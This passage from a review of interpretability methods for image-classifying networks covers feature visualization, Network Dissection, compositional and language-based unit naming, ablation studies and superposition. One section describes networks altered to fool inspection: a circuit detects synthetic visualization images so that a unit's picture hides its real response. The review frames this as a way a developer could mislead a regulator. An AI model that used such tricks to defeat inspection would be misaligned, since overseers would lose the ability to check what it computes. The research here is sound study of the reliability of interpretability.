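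Zeiler and Fergus checked the projections by sliding a grey square over the photograph, and the activity in the feature map dropped when the square covered the structure visible in the projection. In AlexNet's second layer, the projections showed artefacts from the first layer's stride of 4, so they reduced the stride to 2 and the first filters from 11×11 to 7×7. The share of validation images whose label was not among the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

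However, some of the detail that makes these pictures convincing comes from the source photograph. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) observes that the pictures tend to keep much of the photograph's detail. This is probably because the switches record where the strongest responses were. In *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), projections through a network with max pooling kept many of the input's edges, but projections through one with average pooling, which has no switches, had no discernible structure. A sharp projection is therefore weak evidence that the unit is selective for the details in it. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method does not always work well without max pooling and proposes an alternative, guided backpropagation, which is the gradient method that Fu compared with occlusion.

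### Feature visualization

Feature visualization creates an image by optimisation instead of using a photograph. Olah and colleagues argue that this separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it, because optimisation does not favour adding a dog's face if the eyes alone activate the unit.

Erhan and colleagues stated the idea in 2009 as a search for the image x with the highest activation a(x) among all images of a fixed overall size ρ:

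```
x* = argmax a(x)    subject to  ‖x‖ = ρ
```

"Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network" searches for the image that most activates a unit while holding the image's norm fixed. Without this constraint, the search could often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. The search starts from random pixels, computes the gradient of the activation with respect to each pixel, moves the image a small step in that direction and rescales it, repeating until the activation stops rising. For a first-layer unit, the result is a scaled copy of the filter. For deeper units, the paper reports as a surprise that most of nine random starting images led to roughly the same pattern. But the networks were small and not convolutional, and the images were handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels and natural patches of 12×12.

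On deep convolutional networks, the same procedure mostly produces noise. The image fills with fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but look like nothing in a photograph. Olah and colleagues say that the cause is not fully understood, but that strides and pooling seem to be an important part of it, because they create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Later methods therefore subtract a penalty R(x), called a regulariser, which is large for unnatural images:

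```
x* = argmax [ a(x) − λ R(x) ]

each step:  x ← x + η · gradient of [ a(x) − λ R(x) ]
```

Here λ is the weight of the penalty and η is the step size. One common penalty is total variation, one version of which adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A checkerboard of zeros and ones on a 224×224 image has a penalty of 99,904, while a single vertical edge from 0 to 1 has a penalty of 224. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new regularisers to get more recognisable pictures. Such penalties are still used. *SALVE* (2025), for example, combines total variation, a limit on large pixel values and random transformations. A penalty on fine detail also discourages genuine edges and textures, so Olah and colleagues relied mainly on two other techniques.

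**Jitter** shifts the image by a few random pixels before each optimisation step. A checkerboard that activates a unit only when it lines up with the network's strides loses its effect after a one-pixel shift, but an eye or a curve still activates the unit. Optimisation therefore tends to produce patterns that keep the activation high on average over many shifts. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5°, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding.

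With **frequency-based parameters**, the optimiser adjusts the strengths of waves that add up to the image (its Fourier representation) instead of individual pixels. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so broad waves carry more energy than fine ones. Olah and colleagues rescaled the waves to compensate, which makes broad shapes easier to build up and fine noise slower to appear. They also separated the colour channels, which are correlated in photographs. In principle, this changes the route of the optimisation but not the best possible image. They got better pictures sooner, but could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different solutions.

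Neither technique reveals whether a unit responds to more than one thing, because optimisation usually produces one extreme example. Olah and colleagues therefore optimised several images at once and added a **diversity term** that rewards differences between them:

```
G(i, j)    = Σ over positions of  a_i · a_j
diversity  = − Σ over pairs of images of  cosine similarity( G of one, G of the other )
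```

The matrix G records which channels of a layer respond together, regardless of where in the image. For one unit, a single optimised image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. A set of images optimised to differ from one another included some without eyes and one with upward curves, so fur texture was a better guess. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, and they included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. Another unit responded to several kinds of ball. But optimising for difference can also add unrelated details, such as stray eyes, and may not separate footballs from tennis balls as cleanly as real photographs do.

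*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* takes regularisation further by searching only among images that a separate network, trained to generate images, can produce. The results look almost real. However, if a picture shows a complete dog, it is hard to know whether the unit responds to the whole dog or only to an ear, with the generator filling in the rest. *A Distributional View* argues that hand-designed regularisers may also introduce biases, and proposes a method called EnergyDPS instead.

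### Magnitude-constrained optimisation for deeper networks

The 2017 recipe worked well on GoogLeNet and VGG, but Fel, Boissin and colleagues found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) that it failed on more modern networks no matter how many transformations they added. They averaged the frequencies in a vision transformer's visualizations of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found far more energy in fine waves than photographs have. The recipe made fine waves grow more slowly, but this was evidently not enough to keep them out.

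Their method, MACO, uses a strict constraint instead of a penalty. Each wave in the Fourier representation has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its alignment. MACO sets all magnitudes to their averages over natural images and lets the optimiser change only the phases:

```
image = inverse Fourier transform of ( r · e^(iφ) )

r   average magnitudes over natural images, fixed
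φ   phases, optimised
```

Varying only the phases halves the number of values to optimise and makes the weight λ unnecessary. Fel and colleagues chose to vary the phases because people recognise objects mainly from phase. The only random transformations MACO needs are added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

For units in the final layer of a modern ResNet-50, VGG16 recognised the intended class in 90% of the MACO images but in only 20% of those from the 2017 method. Another measure, which compares the distributions of synthetic and natural images, improved only slightly, from 318 to 313 (lower is better). MACO images also helped people more in an experiment with 174 participants. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to show what neurons encode.

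Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. A unit that responds to an unnaturally fine pattern may need an image with unnatural frequencies, which MACO rules out. Because MACO fixes the magnitude of each frequency, every image also has the same balance of coarse and fine detail, whether the unit prefers clear sky or wire mesh.

### Networks altered to mislead

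In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a unit's visualization has to reflect how the unit responds to photographs. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test images. They built two kinds of network in which this happens.

The first contains what they call a fooling circuit. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. Geirhos and colleagues added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, and wired up a new unit A. With a very large constant k, the circuit amounts to:

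```
B = max(0, D − k·E)
C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E))
A = B + C
```

Geirhos and colleagues built a circuit that makes a unit respond to feathers in photographs while its feature visualization shows a donut. They could also make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa. The circuit uses a classifier to tell photographs from the synthetic images produced during visualization, and the unit passes on a different signal for each. This works because synthetic images are easy to recognise at every stage, from the initial noise to the finished picture. The classifier was right on 99.49% of test images. When they altered the whole final layer of GoogLeNet in this way, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

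The second method needs no classifier. It adds units that are inactive on natural images and turn on only at the much higher activations that synthetic images usually reach. In one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

The fooling circuit is weak evidence about ordinary networks because it was added deliberately, and ordinary training gives no obvious reason to expect a detector for synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues present the altered networks as a proof of concept and acknowledge that most developers have good intentions. But a regulator may have to inspect a network supplied by a company with something to hide, and if inspectors look for a known trick, the developer could use another. The second method also exploits a property of the unaltered ResNet-50, the large gap between its activations for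 photographs and for synthetic images.

### Unaltered networks

The more important test is therefore whether ordinary networks also process visualizations and photographs differently. Geirhos and colleagues examined units in the final layer of an unaltered GoogLeNet, because each of these units stands for a known class. If a visualization of "cat" explains how the network handles cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They scaled the similarity of activations in each layer so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

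The images' unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain this. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from NINCO, a dataset whose classes are not in ImageNet. Through most of the network, NINCO photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than ImageNet photographs were to visualizations of their class.

They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence supports a slightly narrower claim, because they compared only ten classes, used the 2017 method, and did not test visualizations of intermediate units. Some difference is expected, since a visualization leaves out the backgrounds that photographs of a class share. But a similarity near 0 in the middle layers is much lower than one would hope, because these layers supposedly represent the object parts that a good picture of a cat should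 show. The visualization is therefore a poor guide to the intermediate steps, though its pattern may still activate the unit when it appears in photographs.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) suggests that the mismatch can be avoided. Its method starts from a photograph instead of noise and adds a penalty for moving too far from the photograph's activations in an early layer. With a suitable weight on this penalty, images optimised for a class followed paths through the network that were closer, on average, to those of natural images of the class than the natural images' paths were to one another. Without the penalty, the optimised images drifted towards ordinary feature visualizations. The method can also add a feature that was never there. When it is applied to a photograph of an iguana with "school bus" as the target class, it changes the image substantially, and a viewer might wrongly conclude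 that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. Starting from a photograph does not prevent deliberate manipulation either. When Geirhos and colleagues did so, their silent units still controlled the result.

### What an extreme example can prove

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could conclude from a perfect visualization, one that gives the images with the highest and lowest possible activation and the two values. A simple case has a single input x between 0 and 1, a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. Two units fit this description:

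| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At x = 0.5, one unit is at its minimum and the other at its maximum. Any prediction based on the visualization will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them, and always answering 0.5 would do no worse. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same holds for neural networks in general, even if the activation is known never to fall as the inputs increase. The visualization can't guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees require knowing a lot about the unit, for example that its response is a straight-line function of a single input or changes only slowly as the image changes.

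The argument also applies to exemplars, because two units can share their ten strongest images and differ on all the others. However, it proves only that misleading units are possible, not that training often produces them, and Borowski and colleagues' participants used synthetic images to predict activations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how common misleading units are. They found tentative evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. Across 84 GoogLeNet units, people's interpretability scores tended to be lower when the gradient changed direction more in the first steps of optimisation from an exemplar (a correlation of −0.36). The scores showed no such relationship with how far the whole path departed from a straight line, so Geirhos and colleagues regard the result as preliminary.

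## How units are given names

People still have to interpret exemplars and feature visualizations. In their 2014 study of scene networks, Zhou and colleagues had people describe each unit's strongest image patches in a short phrase. This is feasible for the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but not for the many thousands in later networks, so researchers have tried to automate the naming. A name allows a stricter test than a picture does, because anyone can check whether the unit responds where the name applies and not elsewhere.

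### Network Dissection

The best-known automatic method compares units with photographs whose contents are already labelled. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, merged five annotated collections into a dataset called Broden, which covers about 1,200 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels. A pixel on the leg of a black cat, for example, has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels cover the whole image. The procedure for one unit is:

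1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's feature map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the entries exceed, counted over the whole dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image. Each entry sits at the centre of its receptive field, and interpolation fills in the values between entries.
4. Mark the pixels that reach the threshold. These form the unit's mask.
5. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the mask and the concept, and divide by the number that lie in at least one of them. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
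6. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

A single row of pixels is enough to follow the calculation:

```
feature map           0     4     8     0
enlarged map        0  1  3  5  7  6  2  0
unit's mask         0  0  0  1  1  1  0  0     (threshold 5)
"dog" label         0  0  0  0  1  1  1  1
```

Two pixels lie in both rows and five in at least one, so the IoU for this image alone is 2/5 = 0.4. But the counts include every image in the dataset. If the unit's mask covers three pixels of a rug in a second image with no dog, the IoU falls to 2/8 = 0.25. If a dog then fills all eight pixels of a third image and the unit stays below its threshold, the IoU falls to 2/16 = 0.125. The unit would still be named "dog", because its score is three times the required minimum.

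The cut-off of 0.04 is low. If a unit's mask and the dogs in the dataset each cover 0.5% of all pixels, an IoU of 0.04 requires only 7.7% of the mask to lie on dogs. That is about 15 times what chance would produce, so the name is informative, but 92% of the unit's strongest responses could be to other things. Bau and colleagues found that the ranking of networks stayed the same with other cut-offs, which supports comparisons between networks but not the name of any one unit.

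Common concepts have the opposite problem. Because the mask always covers about 0.5% of the pixels, if 10% of a dataset's pixels were red, a unit that responded only to red could score at most 0.005/0.1 = 0.05. A colour that covered more than 12.5% of the pixels could never pass. The choice of threshold therefore affects which kinds of names appear. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, tried looser thresholds and found that more units received names of colours and textures. For example, two units that had been named after paintings and horses both became "brown".

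In an AlexNet trained on scenes, human raters considered descriptions valid for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5). When Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most strongly activated these 194 units, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of those written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Some disagreements were about wording as much as substance. For example, the program called one unit "chequered" and people called it "windows".

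The method can only assign names from its vocabulary, so a unit without a name may still be understandable. Zhou, Bau and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a pattern that Broden lacks, and "wooden stool chair leg" as one that is finer than Broden's labels. A unit that responds reliably to such chair legs would score badly on "chair", because its mask would miss most of the area of most chairs.

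### Layers, architectures and training tasks

Counting names allowed researchers to compare whole networks. Bau and colleagues used the number of different concepts that have at least one unit in a layer, which they call unique detectors. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers of AlexNet, and objects and parts were more common in conv5. This agrees with the usual account of depth, but the human descriptions show how gradual the change is. The table gives the number of interpretable units of each type in the scene-trained AlexNet, as reported by Zhou and colleagues in the extended study:

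| Layer | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene | All units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 96 |
| conv3 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 | 384 |
| conv5 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 | 256 |

The third layer already had nearly as many object units as the fifth, although they made up a smaller share (28% against 45%). Some early units named after objects may respond to something simpler. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, for example, Network Dissection named one early unit "sky", but people had written "blue" for it.

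ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that deeper networks allow greater interpretability. But the layers also differ in width, and a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. VGG16 had the most unique detectors relative to its number of units. Widening AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units added many unique detectors and barely changed accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more.

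The training task had a large effect on the number of unique detectors. For the same architecture, networks trained to classify scenes had more than networks trained on ImageNet's objects. One explanation is that scenes contain several objects, so a network that has to recognise bedrooms benefits from units for beds and lamps. Another is that Broden may favour scene networks, since it takes many of its labels from a collection of annotated scenes and lacks the animal species that ImageNet networks have to tell apart. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

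Bau and colleagues also examined self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled data by solving a task such as putting the pieces of an image in order. These networks had many texture units but relatively few object units. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour units, since its inputs had no colour. One trained to predict the sound that goes with a video frame had some units for people and cars, which make characteristic sounds. These cases fit well with Bau and colleagues' hypothesis that units come to represent whatever the training task requires.

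The same influence appears in individual units when a network is retrained. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet on ImageNet and then on scenes. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept their names. One unit that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls, and others went from dogs to horses and cows. Of the 117 units that changed, 47 kept a preference for a similar shape, 31 for a similar texture and 18 for similar colours. The "white dog" unit had presumably been responding to a simpler pattern that was useful for both tasks.

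Networks with more named units were not always more accurate. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy on scenes from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors.

### What happens when the units are mixed

All these results assume that single units are the right things to name. An earlier study of neural networks had concluded that they were not special, because random combinations of units looked just as meaningful. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the representation, which means replacing the units with mixtures of them in a way that loses no information. With two units A and B, a rotation by 45° gives:

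```
                          A      B      (A + B)/√2     (A − B)/√2
photograph of a dog      10      0         7.1            7.1
photograph of a lamp      0     10         7.1           −7.1
```

The first mixture alone doesn't distinguish the dog from the lamp, but the two mixtures together do, because adding or subtracting them recovers the original values. The experiment mixed all 256 units in conv5 of the scene-trained AlexNet in the same way, so that each new unit was a random mixture of all the old ones. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, though smaller rotations reduced it less.

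In principle, the rotation doesn't reduce accuracy, because a later layer can undo it. To check that a network could also learn from the rotated units, Zhou and colleagues kept the lower layers of an AlexNet fixed and retrained the top layers, once on the original units and once on randomly rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones. A network can therefore be about as accurate with far fewer nameable units, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether people can name a network's units.

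Single units thus match human concepts much more often than random mixtures of units do. One likely reason is ReLU, which acts on each unit separately and so treats the original units differently from mixtures of them. But the experiment tested only random mixtures, so a carefully chosen mixture might still match a concept better than any single unit does.

It may also explain why the earlier study reached the opposite conclusion. Zhou and colleagues show a random mixture whose strongest patches consistently contain heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than the best single unit's. Someone who looked only at the strongest patches could easily judge the two equally good.

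### Bus detectors that respond to other things

An overlap of 7.7% can be enough to give a unit a name, so some named units should respond mostly to other things. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, using 49 units that Network Dissection had named "bus" in GoogLeNet and VGG16. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from three bus classes. For every unit, at least 40 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly were not from a bus class. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" had no images from a bus class among its top 100.

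The names had some basis, since each of these units responded more strongly on average to buses than to other images. For the best unit, 58 of the 100 images that produced the strongest responses were of buses, when chance would give 0.3. The test was also somewhat strict, because ImageNet assigns each photograph only one class, so a bus in the background of a photograph labelled "traffic light" would count as an error. Still, someone who used the name "bus" to predict which images produced these units' strongest responses would often be wrong.

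The images that activate a unit most strongly can all show the same thing even if the unit is a poor detector of it. Zhou and colleagues' 2014 study called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed the same thing. In AlexNet's first layer after the convolutions, Gale and colleagues found a unit for which 59 of these 60 images showed Monarch butterflies. But those 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 correctly classified Monarchs in the dataset, and 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all. When the activation threshold was low enough to include most Monarchs, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else.

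That last figure sounds worse than it is, because Monarchs made up only 0.17% of the images. If a unit responded to every Monarch and to 10% of the other images, about 98% of its responses would still be false alarms. The other two numbers are more damaging, and suggest that the unit responds to some feature that is common in Monarchs but isn't always visible, such as a pattern of orange and black.

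Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, though they acknowledge that this depends on how strictly the term is defined. They also asked people whether a unit's synthetic images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of participants said yes for only 4.3% of AlexNet's conv5 units, compared with 59.3% in the output layer. Participants had to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so these figures don't show how many units people could describe in some way.

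### Combining concepts with logic

Some units get a poor name because no single word fits. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection by combining concepts with the operators AND, OR and NOT. The search begins with the ten concepts that have the highest IoU, combines each with every other concept, keeps the ten best formulas and repeats. Mu and Andreas applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes.

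The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept per unit to 0.099 with up to ten. Network Dissection had named one unit "bullring" with a score of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, including baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluding football fields, raised the score to 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports grounds in general.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units with such formulas and considered 69% meaningful and 31% polysemantic. The meaningful ones included units that the vocabulary could describe only indirectly. One matched "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Another matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", all of which have vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. This classification therefore depends partly on whether the person reading the formula notices what its terms have in common.

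Longer formulas also have an unfair advantage, because allowing another term can raise the best available score but never lower it. Even with ten terms, the mean IoU was below 0.1, and a list of ten places is harder to use for predictions than a single word. Mu and Andreas do offer some evidence that the scores reflect something real, since the network's predictions were more accurate when units with a high IoU were active (a correlation of 0.31).

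Later work addresses weaknesses of the method. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that the formulas describe only a unit's highest activations, so they search for separate formulas for several activation ranges. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that keeping only ten candidates at each step may miss the best formula, but an exhaustive search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. *CoSy* (2024) notes that the method also needs labelled pixels and mainly suits convolutional units. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the human labels with masks made by another model, so users can add a missing concept and run the search again.

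### Descriptions in ordinary language

Models that connect images with text made it possible to name units without labelled pixels. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main approaches. MILAN, from 2022, trains a small network to describe the image regions that activate a unit most strongly. Describe-and-Dissect uses existing language models to write the description. MAIA is an agent built on a language model that can also run experiments, such as editing an image and checking how the unit's activation changes.

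CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to score how well each entry in a long list of words fits each image. It then picks the word whose scores most closely follow the unit's activations. The list can contain any word, but the method can only choose names from the list. A later method, Linear Explanations, describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, and fits the weights to the unit's whole range of activations.

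Free-text descriptions are not limited to a fixed vocabulary, but a language model can write a fluent description of any set of images, including those for a unit that responds to nothing in particular. Network Dissection, by contrast, calculates a score for every name. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) similarly criticizes methods which rely on the images that most strongly activate a unit, since some units may not have a well-defined function.

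### Testing the descriptions

The usual check has been to show raters a unit's strongest images and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show with a small example why this is not enough. Take six images, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that responds only to the three pets:

| Name | Share of activating images that fit the name | Share of fitting images that activate the unit | IoU |
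|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a unit responds to all pets and nothing else. The usual check measures only how much of what the unit responds to fits the name, so "animal" scores as well as "pet". Measuring only how much of the named concept the unit responds to can't distinguish "dog" from "pet". Intersection over union (IoU) identifies "pet" as the right name because it counts both kinds of error.

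They turned this into two tests for 18 ways of scoring names. The first test removes a random half of a concept's labels, as if the name were too narrow. The second adds an equal number of labels to random images, as if it were too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests. Only five did: IoU, F1 (which ranks names in the same order as IoU), correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, a measure designed for rare concepts. In the second test, the score based on the strongest images did not fall for any unit.

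This partly supports Network Dissection, because its score is sound even if its cut-off is low and its vocabulary limited. It also weakens the evidence from Bau and colleagues' own raters, who saw only the patches that activated each unit most strongly. Correlation did better than the other measures on units whose correct names are known, such as those in a network's final layer.

In their other 2025 study, Oikarinen and colleagues used correlation to compare the methods on the last convolutional block of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A separate model, SigLIP, estimated how well each name fits each image:

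| Method | Mean correlation with the unit's activation |
|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 |
| MAIA | 0.14 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 |
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.24 |

CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations scored higher than the two methods built on large language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, and Linear Explanations also came first with human raters. Oikarinen and colleagues think the language models' descriptions are often too specific because they are based only on the images that activate a unit most strongly. They also think the quality of these descriptions varies more from unit to unit. They add that Network Dissection might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained on scenes, which suit its vocabulary.

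All the scores are low. A correlation of 0.24 means that the name accounts for about 6% of the variation in a unit's activation across ordinary photographs. Some of the shortfall comes from SigLIP's errors, and some from the fact that a name such as "dog" can't predict how strongly a unit responds to one dog compared with another. Even so, the names leave out most of what these units do. One version of Linear Explanations, which used an average of 4.4 concepts per unit, reached 0.29.

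The newest tests generate or edit images. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* generates images from a proposed name and checks whether they activate the unit. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to revise names repeatedly, erases the named object from a photograph and preserves the rest of the scene. For two ResNet-50 units named "volcano" and "steam train", erasing the object reduced the activation to nearly zero. As with occlusion, this shows that the response depended on something in the erased area, but not what it was.

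The most recent study, *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026), applies the same idea to the visual cortex of monkeys. It used deep networks trained to predict the responses of recorded neurons. A language model described what each neuron's strongest images had in common, and an image generator drew new pictures from the description. For 96% of 205 neurons in area V4, which processes shapes, colours and textures, these pictures produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images, compared with about 10% for random photographs. In V1, an earlier area, pictures based on descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for only 56% of neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that language may lack words for the simple features involved.

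These are impressive results for verbal descriptions, but *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* points out that tests with generated images can't detect a name that is too narrow. Pictures made from the word "dog" would all activate the pet unit, so "dog" would pass even though the unit also responds to other pets. Such a test can show that a description is sufficient for a strong response, but not that it covers everything the unit responds to. To find what a name leaves out, researchers have to look at images that activate the unit but don't fit the name.

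### Whether selective units matter to the network

A unit can have a correct name even if the network doesn't use it. One way to test whether the network uses a unit is ablation, which means setting the unit's output to zero and measuring the loss of accuracy. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues reported that units selective for one class were no more important than others, and that networks with more selective units generalised no better to new images, and sometimes worse. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) recounts this result and the reply from Bolei Zhou and colleagues, who repeated the ablations. They found that removing a selective unit does reduce accuracy on particular classes, though not always the one it is selective for. Accuracy on other classes can rise at the same time, which hides the loss in the overall figure.

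In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues pursued this further with a VGG16 trained on scenes. They removed units in groups and measured recognition of each scene class separately. Removing a small group of the units most important for a class harmed recognition of that class far more than removing a much larger number of unimportant ones. This is good evidence that an ordinary network relies on particular units for particular decisions.

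Leavitt and Morcos object that ablation has limits in both directions. If several units do the same job, removing one changes little, however important the job is. And because the rest of the network has learned to rely on a unit, damage after its removal doesn't show that the network needed to develop such a unit in the first place. They therefore changed the training. For each unit, they calculated a selectivity index from its average activation for different classes:

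```
selectivity = (highest class average − average for all other classes)
              / (highest class average + average for all other classes)
```

A unit whose average activation is 2 for the class that activates it most and 1 for the others has a selectivity of 1/3, close to the mean of 0.35 in the researchers' ordinary ResNet-18. They then added a term to the training objective that penalises or rewards selectivity. Reducing the mean to 0.22 raised accuracy on a small version of ImageNet from 51.6% to 53.6%, and accuracy at a mean of 0.12 was still as good as without the penalty. Under the penalty, the most selective combinations of units they could find also became less selective, so the network had not simply moved its selectivity from single units into combinations. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy, to about 25% in the most extreme case.

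So convolutional networks can classify images well with units that are much less selective than those they normally develop. But the 2020 ablations suggest that an ordinary network does use the selective units it has. The selectivity index is also a doubtful measure. Gale and colleagues point out that a unit that responds to only one image gets a perfect score of 1, and they found a unit in AlexNet that scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws. However, Leavitt and Morcos confirmed that their penalty also lowers selectivity on a second measure.

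Selectivity for a class is different from selectivity for a concept. A unit that responds to every wheel and nothing else would be easy to name, but its class selectivity index would be modest because buses, bicycles and tractors all have wheels. A network trained to avoid class selectivity could still contain many such units, and Leavitt and Morcos did not test whether people could name them.

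## Why one unit can respond to seemingly unrelated things

For some units, no single name describes everything they respond to. The best-known example is 4e:55, which is channel 55 of the late layer mixed4e in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They concluded that the three don't share a visual feature, because the unit's feature visualizations showed cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct patterns.

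Polysemantic units like this are hard to predict, since a person who has seen only the cats won't expect a response to a car. The example also influenced later research. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) cited it when arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

Other units in the same network seem to respond to only one kind of thing. *Curve Detectors*, an article in the online journal Distill, examines a family of units in an earlier layer that respond to curved lines. Each unit responds most strongly to curves in a particular orientation, and together the units cover all orientations. The article argues that detecting curves is their only meaningful function. To test this, it classifies photographs that activated a curve detector to different degrees and checks which parts of each photograph were responsible. Weak activations often came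 from edges and angles. The article treats these as a natural extension of curve detection, which is reasonable, since a short straight edge matches part of a gentle curve. It concludes that any second function would have to be rare.

### Three features in two units

It is not obvious why training that can produce a curve detector would also produce 4e:55. For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a layer can store more features than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked out this hypothesis on very small networks. Each feature is stored as a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across several units, and the directions overlap.

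The smallest useful case has two units and three features, with directions 120° apart:

```
               unit 1    unit 2
cat face        0.5       0.87
car front       0.5      −0.87
teapot         −1         0
```

When an image contains one of these features at full strength, the two units take the values in that feature's row. When it contains several, the units take the sum of their rows. To read out a feature, a later layer multiplies each unit's value by the matching number in that feature's row, adds the two products and applies ReLU. For a cat alone, the cat read-out is 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.87 · 0.87 ≈ 1. The car read-out is 0.5 · 0.5 − 0.87 · 0.87 ≈ −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, removing the interference. The same happens to the teapot read-out.

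| In the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat read-out | Car read-out | Teapot read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| teapot | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cat and car | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| cat and faint car (0.5) | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

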